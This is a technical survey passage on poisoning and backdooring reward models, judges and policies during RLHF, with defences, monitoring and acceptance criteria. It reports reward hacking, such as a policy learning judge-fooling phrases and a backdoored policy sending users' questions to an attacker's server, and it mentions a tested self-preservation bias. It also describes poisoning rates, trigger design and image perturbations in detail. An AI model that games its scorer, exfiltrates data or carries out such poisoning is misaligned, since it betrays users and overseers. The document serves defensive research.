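Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a harder case with Llama 2 models. Their attacker is an annotator who labels preference data. The annotator adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as better, hoping the final model will obey any harmful request containing the trigger. The table gives the results for a reward model and a policy with 7 billion parameters each.

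| Share of preference data poisoned | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | Effect on the policy after one pass of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | None |
| 0.5% | 43% | No working backdoor |
| 4% | 30% | No working backdoor |
| 5% | 28% | Backdoor works |
| 10% | 27% | Backdoor works more strongly |

Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, made the reward model prefer the harmful response more often than not when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74% regardless of how much data was poisoned. The policy picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, even though the reward model's accuracy hardly changed between 4% and 5%. Even a tester who knew the trigger could not have predicted from accuracy alone which reward model would corrupt its policy.

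Rando and Tramèr point out that more poisoning also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong choices and puts more triggered prompts into the policy's training. With 3% poisoning, the backdoor reached the policy if training ran for two passes or the attacker targeted a single topic. All these results assume that the team reuses the reward model's prompts to train the policy. With new prompts, the trigger might never appear.

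### Several attackers at different stages

Poisoning the reward model may not be enough by itself. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated poisoning attacks at two stages, one on the examples that teach the policy to refuse harmful requests and the other on the reward model's preference data.

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) made the policy comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning with a clean reward model then cut this rate to almost zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data, and none of the policy's, had almost no effect. When the researchers poisoned both with the same trigger, the backdoor survived in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

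Each attack probably supplied what the other lacked. The poisoned policy wrote harmful responses during training, and the backdoored reward model rewarded them. When the two attacks used different triggers, the attack on the reward model had almost no effect. A round of direct preference optimisation on clean data between the two stages also suppressed most of the policy's backdoor before the reward model could reinforce it.

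These results don't fully agree with the earlier ones, in which poisoning 5% of the preference data produced a working backdoor. Rando and Tramèr also put poisoned examples into the policy's earlier training, but they report that their attack works without this. The two groups used different models, which may explain the difference.

If a team builds its reward model and its policy from the same base, a backdoor in that base could give both models the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues' attack worked with a shared trigger in both models, although they planted the two backdoors separately and didn't test a shared base. This risk is another reason to be cautious about sharing a base.

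### Backdoored judges

Backdoors can affect judges even more strongly. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to score responses from 1 to 5, poisoning 10% of its training data and varying how much the attacker could choose. A second model, also controlled by the attacker, wrote the responses and put the trigger in every one. The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare word.

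| What the attacker chooses | Average score from a clean judge | Average score from the poisoned judge | Responses given 5 out of 5 by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, as when posting on websites | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Text and scores, as a dishonest annotator could | 1.4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Text, scores and which examples to poison, as someone who publishes the weights could | 1.5 | 4.9 | 94% |

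GPT-4o-mini gave the poor responses an average score of about 1.6. An attacker with full control could raise the average to 4.6 by poisoning just 1% of the data. On ordinary responses, the judge with the strongest backdoor agreed with GPT-4o-mini slightly more often than the clean judge did.

An attacker who could choose only the text had less success than the table suggests. With two subtler triggers, based on writing style and sentence structure, that attacker didn't raise the scores at all.

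The main experiments measure scores but don't train a policy on them. An honest team's policy would rarely produce the unusual trigger word by chance, though it could drift into a writing style much more easily. Although the stylistic trigger raised scores less than the word did, from 1.8 to 4.0 when the attacker had full control, it might therefore do more harm in training.

### What merging can remove

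Tong and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by averaging the judge's weights with those of another judge, which picks the better of two responses. Both judges were poisoned and came from the same Mistral model. The merged judge gave the triggered responses an average score of 1.6 out of 5 and never gave them a 5. Merging also raised the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary responses from 45% to 54%.

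Two alternatives did less well. Further training on clean data brought the average score down to 2.8 but reduced agreement to 35%. Adding worked examples to the judge's instructions left the average at 4.7.

Merging is cheap, but the arithmetic shows why it may not help with a backdoored base model. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared base and δ the changes that each judge's own training made to them:

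$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \delta_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \delta_B) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_B$$

Averaging halves the changes specific to each judge but keeps all of θ₀. In the experiment, the backdoors were in δ_A and δ_B, so averaging could weaken them, but it would leave a backdoor in θ₀ at full strength.

### From an image reward model to an image generator

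Duan and colleagues traced a planted preference about images from the data to the trained policy. In their more realistic scenario, the attacker can only submit pairs of images, and honest annotators decide which image is better. The attacker makes tiny changes to a good image so that the reward model's vision encoder registers something that people can't see in it, such as a strawberry. Annotators choose the image because it looks good, and the reward model learns to reward strawberries. In a small blind test, people flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images as odd.

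The encoder was clean. The attack worked because the encoder was frozen and public, so the attacker could study it in advance. Reusing a popular encoder therefore carries a risk even if nobody has tampered with it.

About 900 altered pairs, or 2% of the data, were enough to poison the reward model. The table shows how often two image generators produced the planted content when the prompt contained the trigger, before and after GRPO training with the poisoned reward model.

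| Trigger and planted content | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| "Traffic accident", blood | 3.1% → 60.9% | 4.7% → 92.6% |
| "Fruit", strawberry | 9.4% → 85.9% | 6.3% → 89.8% |
| "Old", eyeglasses | 26.6% → 84.4% | 7.8% → 87.5% |
| "Cat", anime style | 3.9% → 53.1% | 0.0% → 2.0% |

The clean reward models had mostly disliked the images with blood, so the poisoned data reversed an existing preference.

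The training failure in the last row occurred even though two kinds of poisoned reward model preferred anime cats in 91% and 88% of test pairs. Stable Diffusion drew no anime cats in 256 attempts before training, so training may have had almost nothing to reinforce. SDXL drew them about 4% of the time, which may have been enough for training to reinforce. Duan and colleagues offer this explanation as plausible but unproven.

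Direct preference optimisation did slightly better with Stable Diffusion, reaching 15.6%. It learns from the supplied images, so the policy doesn't have to generate an anime cat first.

### A preference that travels through scores alone

Anyone who knows where to look can see all these flaws, because the scorer rewards the content the attacker wants. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can transmit a preference by scoring text unrelated to that preference.

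The policies, called students, were Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. Each student generated lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been given a preference for one animal, either by an instruction or by a short round of training. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. The task's rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, and the student never received any text generated by the judge.

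A student's preferences can shift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. To allow for this, the researchers trained students in pairs from the same starting weights. One learned from a judge that preferred, say, sloths, and the other from a judge that preferred lemurs. If B is the log-probability that a student gives to "sloth" minus the one it gives to "lemur", the effect is

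$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

where ΔB is the change over 80 training steps. Anything that moves both students equally cancels out.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two before any judging because only 29% of the student's lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found an effect in the judge's direction, using statistical thresholds that allow about 5% of such findings to be false. Six of the 17 used lists of only numbers. The other 29 did not meet the threshold, which doesn't rule out smaller effects.

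The effects were small. Across the 17 settings, the odds of naming one animal over the other differed between the two students by about 6% in a typical setting and by 18% in the strongest. The students' written answers barely changed, and none of those changes remained convincing after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Kim and Choi also checked that the difference between the judges caused the effect. In two settings, they trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much as before in other ways but no longer picked up the animal preference.

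### The four stages of subliminal transfer

The effect on a student in the first training step is approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

Here η is the step size, A_i is the advantage of list i, and k_i measures how much the student's preference for the animal rises when training makes that list more likely. Kim and Choi use this formula to divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail:

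1. **Emission.** The judge's preference must show in its scores for unrelated text. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal shifted the judge's taste for larger or smaller values.
2. **Absorption.** The lists that the judge favours must be ones that move the student towards the same animal. If A and k are unrelated, the pushes cancel.
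3. **Transfer.** The pushes must add up over the whole run, even though the student's lists keep changing. In some settings, the direction reversed partway through.
4. **Behaviour.** The shift must reach the words the student would use in an answer. In one setting, it changed the probability of an animal's name in lower case but not of the capitalised form that the student used to begin its answers.

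When the judge came from the other model family, emission still occurred in 45 of the 46 settings, but the researchers detected no transfer in any of them. They also detected none with 8-billion-parameter judges, including those from the student's own family. These judges had the same preference but expressed it through different lists, so the process failed at absorption.

Twelve further settings used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Transfer appeared at some point in seven of them, although in two of those seven the student ended up moving against the judge's preference. In three Qwen settings, the student's choices when describing its own manner moved toward the judge's preference, but by one percentage point at most.

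The effect was weak, the models were small, and the score was a log-probability, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary reward model with a scoring layer would pass on a preference in the same way. It does suggest that the risk is greatest when the scorer and the policy are nearly the same model. A scorer built on a different base model should reduce this risk, but it can still pass on any preference that affects how it scores relevant answers.

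### Biases that come with good answers

A policy can also help create the flaw in its own scorer. Developers often collect preference data by having people compare the policy's own responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a Qwen model to respond in one of two ways when a common phrase appeared in the prompt. About half the time, it gave a good answer that mentioned AI, whether or not AI was relevant. The rest of the time, it gave a poor answer that didn't mention AI.

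GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. People who labelled the responses produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1%. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers, it preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time, so its imbalance didn't come from a preference for the mentions themselves. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice, and the reward model trained on these labels preferred the answer that mentioned AI in 77% of similar pairs.

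Reinforcement learning raised the share of the policy's responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The researchers also tested nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a desire for self-preservation, by having the policy write up to 16 responses and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. This selection made all nine biases more common.

To isolate the scorer's effect, they trained two clean policies on the biased preferences, using a new reward model for each. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. These figures come from the checkpoint with the best responses, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rise to 100%. Still, the results suggest that the scorer's bias does much more damage when the policy already tends to combine the bias with good answers.

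Replacing the scorer didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four leading reward models from other developers, and in the controlled pairs all four preferred the version that didn't mention AI. When these models chose the best of several responses from the tampered policy, mentions of AI still increased, because the responses that contained them were better. A scorer can therefore pass the pair tests in the previous section and still strengthen a bias.

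### Reward models designed to resist exploitation

Hahm and colleagues trained the tampered policy with each of three types of reward model that are meant to be harder to exploit. InfoRM is trained to discard information that isn't needed to predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial comparisons to the training data to separate good content from irrelevant features. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the starting policy.

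| Reward model | Highest share of responses mentioning AI | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias, but they also limited the improvement in quality. WARM did nothing to stop the bias, although merging had worked well for the poisoned judges. A likely reason is that all the models in WARM learned the same bias from the same data. Averaging can cancel only the quirks that differ between models.

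Retraining the reward model on new preference data from the improved policy helped only in the fourth and fifth rounds. By then, nearly all the new responses mentioned AI, so mentioning it no longer gave a response an advantage in the comparisons. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

The researchers built this link between bias and quality deliberately, and they say nobody knows whether it arises in ordinary training. A version of the bias without a trigger was just as easy to amplify, and in another test the bias grew when only 5% of the preference pairs carried it. Teams that buy or download preference data therefore have a reason to find out which models wrote the responses.

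### When the policy brings the backdoor

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor in the policy's own base model even if the reward is sound. Lai and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They poisoned only the policy. The reinforcement learning data was clean, and the rewards came from checking answers against known solutions, so there was no learned scorer to corrupt.

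The attacker poisoned an earlier stage of training so that the policy would occasionally send the user's question to the attacker's server, which replied with the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, the policy contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses. Contacting the server was the best way to get the answer right, so reinforcement learning made the policy do it more often. Afterwards, the rate was between 40% and 98% on training questions, depending on the experiment, and between 13% and 30% on new kinds of question.

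The change was sudden. In one Qwen run, the policy never contacted the server during the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. In versions with a trigger, Haiku contacted the server for about 73% of triggered questions and 7% of others.

When the researchers used fewer poisoned examples, the attack failed to amplify the behaviour in the same 600 steps of training. The behaviour may have been too rare to sample. With the 64 responses per step listed for Qwen, a response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about once every 1,560 steps.

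The researchers also had the server ask the policy to recommend a particular brand of 3D printer. Qwen learned to do so, and the share of its answers to 103 new questions that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, including answers for which it hadn't contacted the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertising, so the attack failed, but it kept sending users' questions to the server because nothing in those exchanges looked suspicious enough to refuse.

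Replacing a reward model with automatic checks does not remove the risk of backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data in training that uses such checks can plant a backdoor that disables the model's safeguards.

### What to check before training starts

The policy's starting behaviour determines which flaws training can amplify. Before training, the team can draw several thousand responses from the policy, score them, and read the highest-scoring ones. It should also note how often the policy already produces any behaviour that earlier tests found the scorer rewards. If the scorer gives higher scores to replies that plead with the user to stay, and 5% of the policy's replies already do this, training will have many such replies to reinforce.

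Kim and Choi suggest measuring emission and absorption at this point, because both need only a set of responses from the untrained policy. Of the 12 settings with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the weakest alignment between judge and student showed no transfer. The other nine all moved in the predicted direction at first, but some later reversed, so the test is better for identifying a risk than for predicting where a run will end.

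### What to monitor during training

The average reward recorded in every training run can't reveal a flaw in the scorer, because exploiting the flaw raises the average. The team should also score a sample of responses with an independent reward model that has a different base and different preference data. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent score falls, the policy is probably exploiting its scorer. Sanderson and colleagues used a clean reward model in this way to detect harmful responses. This check won't catch every problem, since the four independent reward models in the tampering experiment also gave higher scores to the biased responses.

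People should also compare fresh pairs of the policy's responses at intervals, so the team can check whether the scorer still agrees with human judgment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that exploitation gets worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

Counting features is cheap because the run produces the responses anyway. With the same error rates as for the pair tests, noticing that a feature has risen from 2% to 5% of responses takes about

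$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.05-0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

responses from each of the two checkpoints. It should count brand names, pleas to stay and anything else that earlier tests flagged. Comparing word frequencies with those of the starting policy may also reveal changes that nobody expected.

The advantages that responses receive can give an earlier warning than how often those responses appear. In the Qwen run, responses that contacted the attacker's server began to receive higher advantages before they became common. A team can log the average advantage of responses with each feature and investigate any feature whose average stays high for no good reason.

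If the policy can use tools, the team should record every call and block internet access that the task doesn't require. The attack on Qwen and Haiku could not have worked without a connection to the server. General safety filters are a poor substitute. Lai and colleagues ran one on 409 responses from the Haiku run, and it flagged 13, none of which had contacted the server. An AI auditor raised 22 alarms, of which one was correct.

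### What to test after training

The team should repeat its backdoor tests on the finished policy, even if the starting policy passed them, because training can make a very rare behaviour common. The tests should include any suspicious strings found by scanning the base models of the policy and the scorer. Measuring average quality on ordinary prompts isn't enough, because in experiments by Duan and colleagues, poisoning changed two standard measures of image quality by no more than 0.6% on such prompts.

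A more direct way to find the scorer's influence is to train a second policy from the same starting weights with a different scorer and compare the two. Kim and Choi needed 8 to 28 pairs of runs per setting to measure small effects, so a single pair will reveal only large ones.

Automatic detection of tampering isn't reliable yet. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts on which the policy's responses fell into two distinct groups, one with much higher rewards than the other. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger. But when they used the method to identify individual triggered prompts, its false alarm rate was 56%.

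For the support assistant, the most useful record may be a count of replies that urge the customer to stay. The team can have the policy answer the same 600 real cancellation requests at each checkpoint. If the share of these replies climbs from 5% to 40% while customers rate the replies no higher than before, the scorer's bias towards "loyalty" is the first thing to investigate.

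## Reducing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept a reward model

After testing, a team will usually have a list of measured biases and no proof that a backdoor is present or absent. The team can then combine several scorers, try to remove a backdoor it hasn't found, retrain on a base model with a better history, or limit what the scorer does.

### Combining scorers

An ensemble combines the scores or votes of several scorers, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three scorers each choose the worse of two responses 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

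$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. Now suppose half of each scorer's errors come from a flaw common to all three. On 5% of pairs, the flaw makes all of them wrong. On the other 95%, each errs independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$0.05 + 0.95\,(3 \times 0.053^2 \times 0.947 + 0.053^3) = 0.058$$

or 5.8%. With nine scorers, the error rate would fall to 0.09% if they were independent, but only to 5.0% with the common flaw.

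Reward models built on the same base may well share a flaw, since they start from the same weights. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a large enough ensemble can recover the ideal reward under favourable conditions, but that ensembling removes only independent errors. The errors of members fine-tuned from one base may not be independent. Averaging the members' weights, which worked against poisoned judges, has the same limitation.

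A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of scorers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of scorers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example with the common flaw, ρ is 0.47, so three scorers provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more scorers at that correlation can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.1.

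### Different pretraining against different fine-tuning

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

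In one test, the reward models chose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that summary with one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. All 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so that accuracy did not reveal these differences.

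Different pretraining didn't remove the errors that all ensemble members shared. When an ensemble trained a dialogue policy, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. The five T5 copies had the same architecture, text corpus and preference data, so they were much more alike than Llama and Qwen are. A team today can get more varied pretraining at little cost by downloading base models from different makers.

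### Errors shared across companies

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture. Agreement was also higher among more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

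Models from different companies may not be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in judges directly, using 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2.

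| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Voting among GPT, Claude and Grok added only about one point to their average accuracy. Errors by frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as errors by the three Gemini models. The error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07, so a weaker model of a different kind can give a more independent second opinion than another frontier model. But the weaker model is wrong more often, and the three-company panel still had the highest majority-vote accuracy.

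The evidence on shared bases is less clear. Hossain and colleagues found that on one dataset, the error correlation was 0.19 higher for judges from the same model family than for judges from different families, but on RewardBench it was slightly lower. Changing the type of scorer may not prevent shared errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language-model judges and commercial models of another kind. A team should therefore measure the overlap in errors on its own labelled pairs instead of inferring it from the names of the bases. This takes hundreds of labels, and even with 400 pairs, the 95% interval for the GPT, Claude and Grok correlation ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

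### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Let q be the true quality of a response, c an error that all scorers share and u_j the error specific to scorer j. The scorer's output is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

Subtracting one scorer's output from another's leaves only u_j − u_k. Disagreement can therefore expose individual errors, but it gives no information about c. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can separate c from q without further assumptions. A good response and a worse one that every scorer overrates by the same amount can receive the same scores. To tell them apart, the team needs outside evidence, such as customers' choices or answers that a program can check.

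Correlations between votes can be misleading. In a simulation by Hossain and colleagues, as the share of pairs that fooled one subgroup of judges grew, the votes became less correlated and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same weakness during training. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability that a judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90% but eventually collapsed, even though the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

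Averaging four judges from different families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. One of the four was the policy itself, so the panel wasn't fully independent. In a separate run with a single judge, including the correct answer in the judge's instructions for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. For a support assistant, the nearest equivalent would be a small set of requests with known outcomes, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

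### Choosing how to combine the scores

For ordinary errors, a plain average is hard to improve on. Afrin and Shihab had judges choose the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems. Averaging five judges was about 3 percentage points more accurate than using a single judge, and none of five more elaborate rules did significantly better than averaging.

If a backdoor in one of three scorers adds 5 points to a response, their average rises by 1.67. With β at 0.25, the policy's formula multiplies that response's relative probability by exp(6.67), or nearly 800. The median would barely move, as long as the other two scorers give the response similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the median and the average on ordinary errors, so using the median for protection should sacrifice little performance.

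However, the median requires comparable scores. Each reward model's scores for a prompt can all include a constant specific to that model. These constants don't affect how an average ranks the responses, but they can change which model supplies the median. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training penalty that pulled the scores toward zero. A team using already trained reward models could instead subtract each model's average score over the responses to the prompt and divide by the usual spread of its scores.

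Running three 8-billion-parameter scorers takes about three times the computation of running one, and their weights take up 48 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation and memory because several scoring layers share one underlying model. These ensembles offer no protection against a backdoored base model, since every scoring layer depends on it.

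### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting another one and then training it away:

1. The defender guesses what the unknown backdoor does, such as making the model comply with harmful requests.
2. The defender plants a dummy backdoor that has the same effect but a known trigger.
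3. The defender trains the model to behave properly when the dummy trigger appears.

This works because triggers with the same effect tend to change the model's hidden states in similar ways, so training away the response to one trigger also weakens the response to the other. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two different triggers had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 1.0.

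The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three types of trigger. The unknown backdoors worked 55% to 93% of the time before treatment and 0% to 7% afterwards. Each stage used only 200 triggered examples, plus ordinary refusals of harmful requests. Quality scores held up for Llama and Qwen but fell for Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The treatment barely worked when the defender's dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the real one disabled refusals.

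*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the neurons that a backdoor uses. The method searches for a string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when that string is present. It shrinks those neurons' weights to a small fraction of their original size. On five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to about 3%, while altering only about 0.1% of the neurons and keeping about 97% of the models' ordinary performance.

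That method also assumes that the backdoor disables refusals. Li and colleagues counted a string as a trigger if it worked at least 90% as well as the real one, but no defender would know how well the real trigger works. Their search could also flag an ordinary jailbreak as a trigger, as other trigger searches have.

Both groups tested models that write text. A reward model doesn't refuse anything, so its team would have to guess at a different effect, such as preferring the worse answer, and nobody has shown that either method would then work. A more basic problem is that a team that never found the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. The researchers could do so because they had planted it. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about their defence. Removal is therefore a reasonable extra precaution on a model the team would accept anyway, but a poor reason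 to keep one that has failed a test.

### Retraining on a better documented base

Replacing the base is often easier than repairing it. Suppose the team has 5,000 preference pairs with 500 tokens in each response, or 5 million tokens in all. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model would need

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^6) = 2.4 \times 10^{17}$$

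operations. A single processor doing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in ten minutes. Most of the cost is in repeating the scans, the pair tests and the trial training runs.

Better documentation narrows the list of people who could have altered the weights, but it doesn't show that the model is clean. Switching to a better-documented base could also raise or lower accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues got gains from changing the base, but they chose bases for accuracy and didn't compare documentation, so their results don't show which is more likely.

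Another option is to use an earlier version of the same model. As with Tulu, it may make a more accurate reward model, and it has been through fewer stages at which someone could have tampered with it. If the only problem is a simple bias such as length, subtracting that bias from the hidden states takes less work than changing the base model.

### Limiting what the scorer does

A scorer can choose among finished responses without training anything. If the policy writes n responses and the scorer picks one, a kind of response that the policy writes with probability p can win at most

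$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

of the time. With 16 responses, a phrase that the policy has a one in a million chance of writing would appear in at most 16 of every million answers, however highly the scorer rates it. In theory, training on the same scorer could raise the phrase to over 99%. The limit is much weaker for common behaviour. If 5% of replies plead with the customer to stay, a biased scorer could choose a plea in up to 56% of cases with 16 responses, or 19% with four. It also gives little protection if users can type the trigger, because a backdoored scorer could then pick the worst response every time.

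Benchmark scores also predict a reward model's performance much better when it selects among sampled answers than when it is used in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers chosen from 16 candidates. However, restricting a reward model to selection means that every answer takes 16 times as much generation, and the policy itself never improves.

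A less severe restriction is to use the reward model only for a short training run that uses the team's own prompts, keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and stops at a fixed step. The team could also train the policy with a different reward model and use this one only as a second check on the result.

### Same family or different family

A scorer and a policy from the same family may share a backdoor, and the scorer may miss the policy's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. In Kim and Choi's experiment, hidden preferences passed only between models of the same family, which is another reason to choose a scorer from a different family.

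The clearest evidence for choosing a reward model from the policy's own family comes from Malik and colleagues. Reward models from the policy's lineage raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60, while those from another lineage often produced no improvement, even with a different penalty weight. But the two lineages shared their pretraining, so crossing between them gave worse results than staying within the lineage, without the protection of a separate base. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers was hard to implement, so their result is only weak evidence about pairing a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy. NVIDIA's use of Alibaba-based judges suggests that mixing families is at least practical.

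The other drawback of using two model families is that it adds a second supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of having released a backdoored base, independently of the other. With one shared base, there is a 1% chance that both the scorer and the policy contain the backdoor. With two bases, there is about a 2% chance that at least one is compromised but only a 0.01% chance that both are. Which risk matters more depends on whether a backdoor in one model is enough to cause harm. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept a backdoor only when the attacker had poisoned both models, which favours using two families. Rando and Tramèr's attack could succeed through the preference data alone, so a second family wouldn't have stopped it.

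On balance, a scorer from a different model family than the policy is the safer choice if the policy still improves in a trial run. If it doesn't, the team can train with a scorer from the policy's family and use one from another family to check a sample of the responses. This takes little extra compute, and although a fault in the second scorer can still mislead the team, the policy isn't trained on its scores.

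### Deciding whether to accept the scorer

The team should set its limits on bias before it sees the results, because people who have already spent a month on a model tend to excuse its biases. The rules below are a starting point, and a reward model that scores medical advice would need stricter ones.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A file fails its hash or signature check, even after a fresh download | Reject the file |
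| A string reverses the ranking of good and bad answers in this model but not in unrelated ones | Reject the part responsible |
| A descent test contradicts the stated parent, and the supplier can't explain why | Reject the part |
| A bias that matters to the product exceeds the limit after retraining | Reject for training |
| A scanner raises an alarm that the team can neither confirm nor dismiss | Restrict |
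| A part has no signature or no record of its training data | Replace it if that is cheap, otherwise restrict |
| A bias is within the limit, but the test was too small to rule out a larger one | Restrict |
| Every check is complete, biases are within their limits, and people prefer the responses from a trial run | Accept for training |

Whether a reward model has a clean scan isn't enough by itself to justify accepting or rejecting it. No scan can rule out every backdoor, so requiring proof that there are none would mean rejecting every reward model.

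The decision record should contain the inventory with its hashes, the result of each test, and what each test could have detected. It should also state the permitted uses, including the penalty weight and the maximum run length, and name the person who can stop a run.

The team should reconsider whether to accept the reward model after any change to a listed part, including a new chat template, a merged adapter or a compressed copy of the weights. It should do the same when training uses a new policy, a new source of prompts, a weaker penalty or a longer run, because each of these can make a harmless flaw harmful. Other reasons to reconsider are a reported backdoor in the base model or in a model that labelled the data, a better scanner, and human judgements that start to diverge from the reward model's scores during training.

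### The support assistant's scorer

Here is how the procedure might work for the 8-billion-parameter scorer in the inventory. All the results in this example are invented.

The base model's signature is valid, and a scan of the base alone finds nothing. After the team merges in the stranger's adapter, the scanner reports a suspicious string. The team has the merged model choose between good and bad replies to 400 customers. Adding the string reverses 68% of its choices, compared with 4% for the base alone and at most 5% for two unrelated models. The team rejects the adapter rather than trying to remove the backdoor, because training a new adapter takes minutes and doesn't require guessing what the stranger intended.

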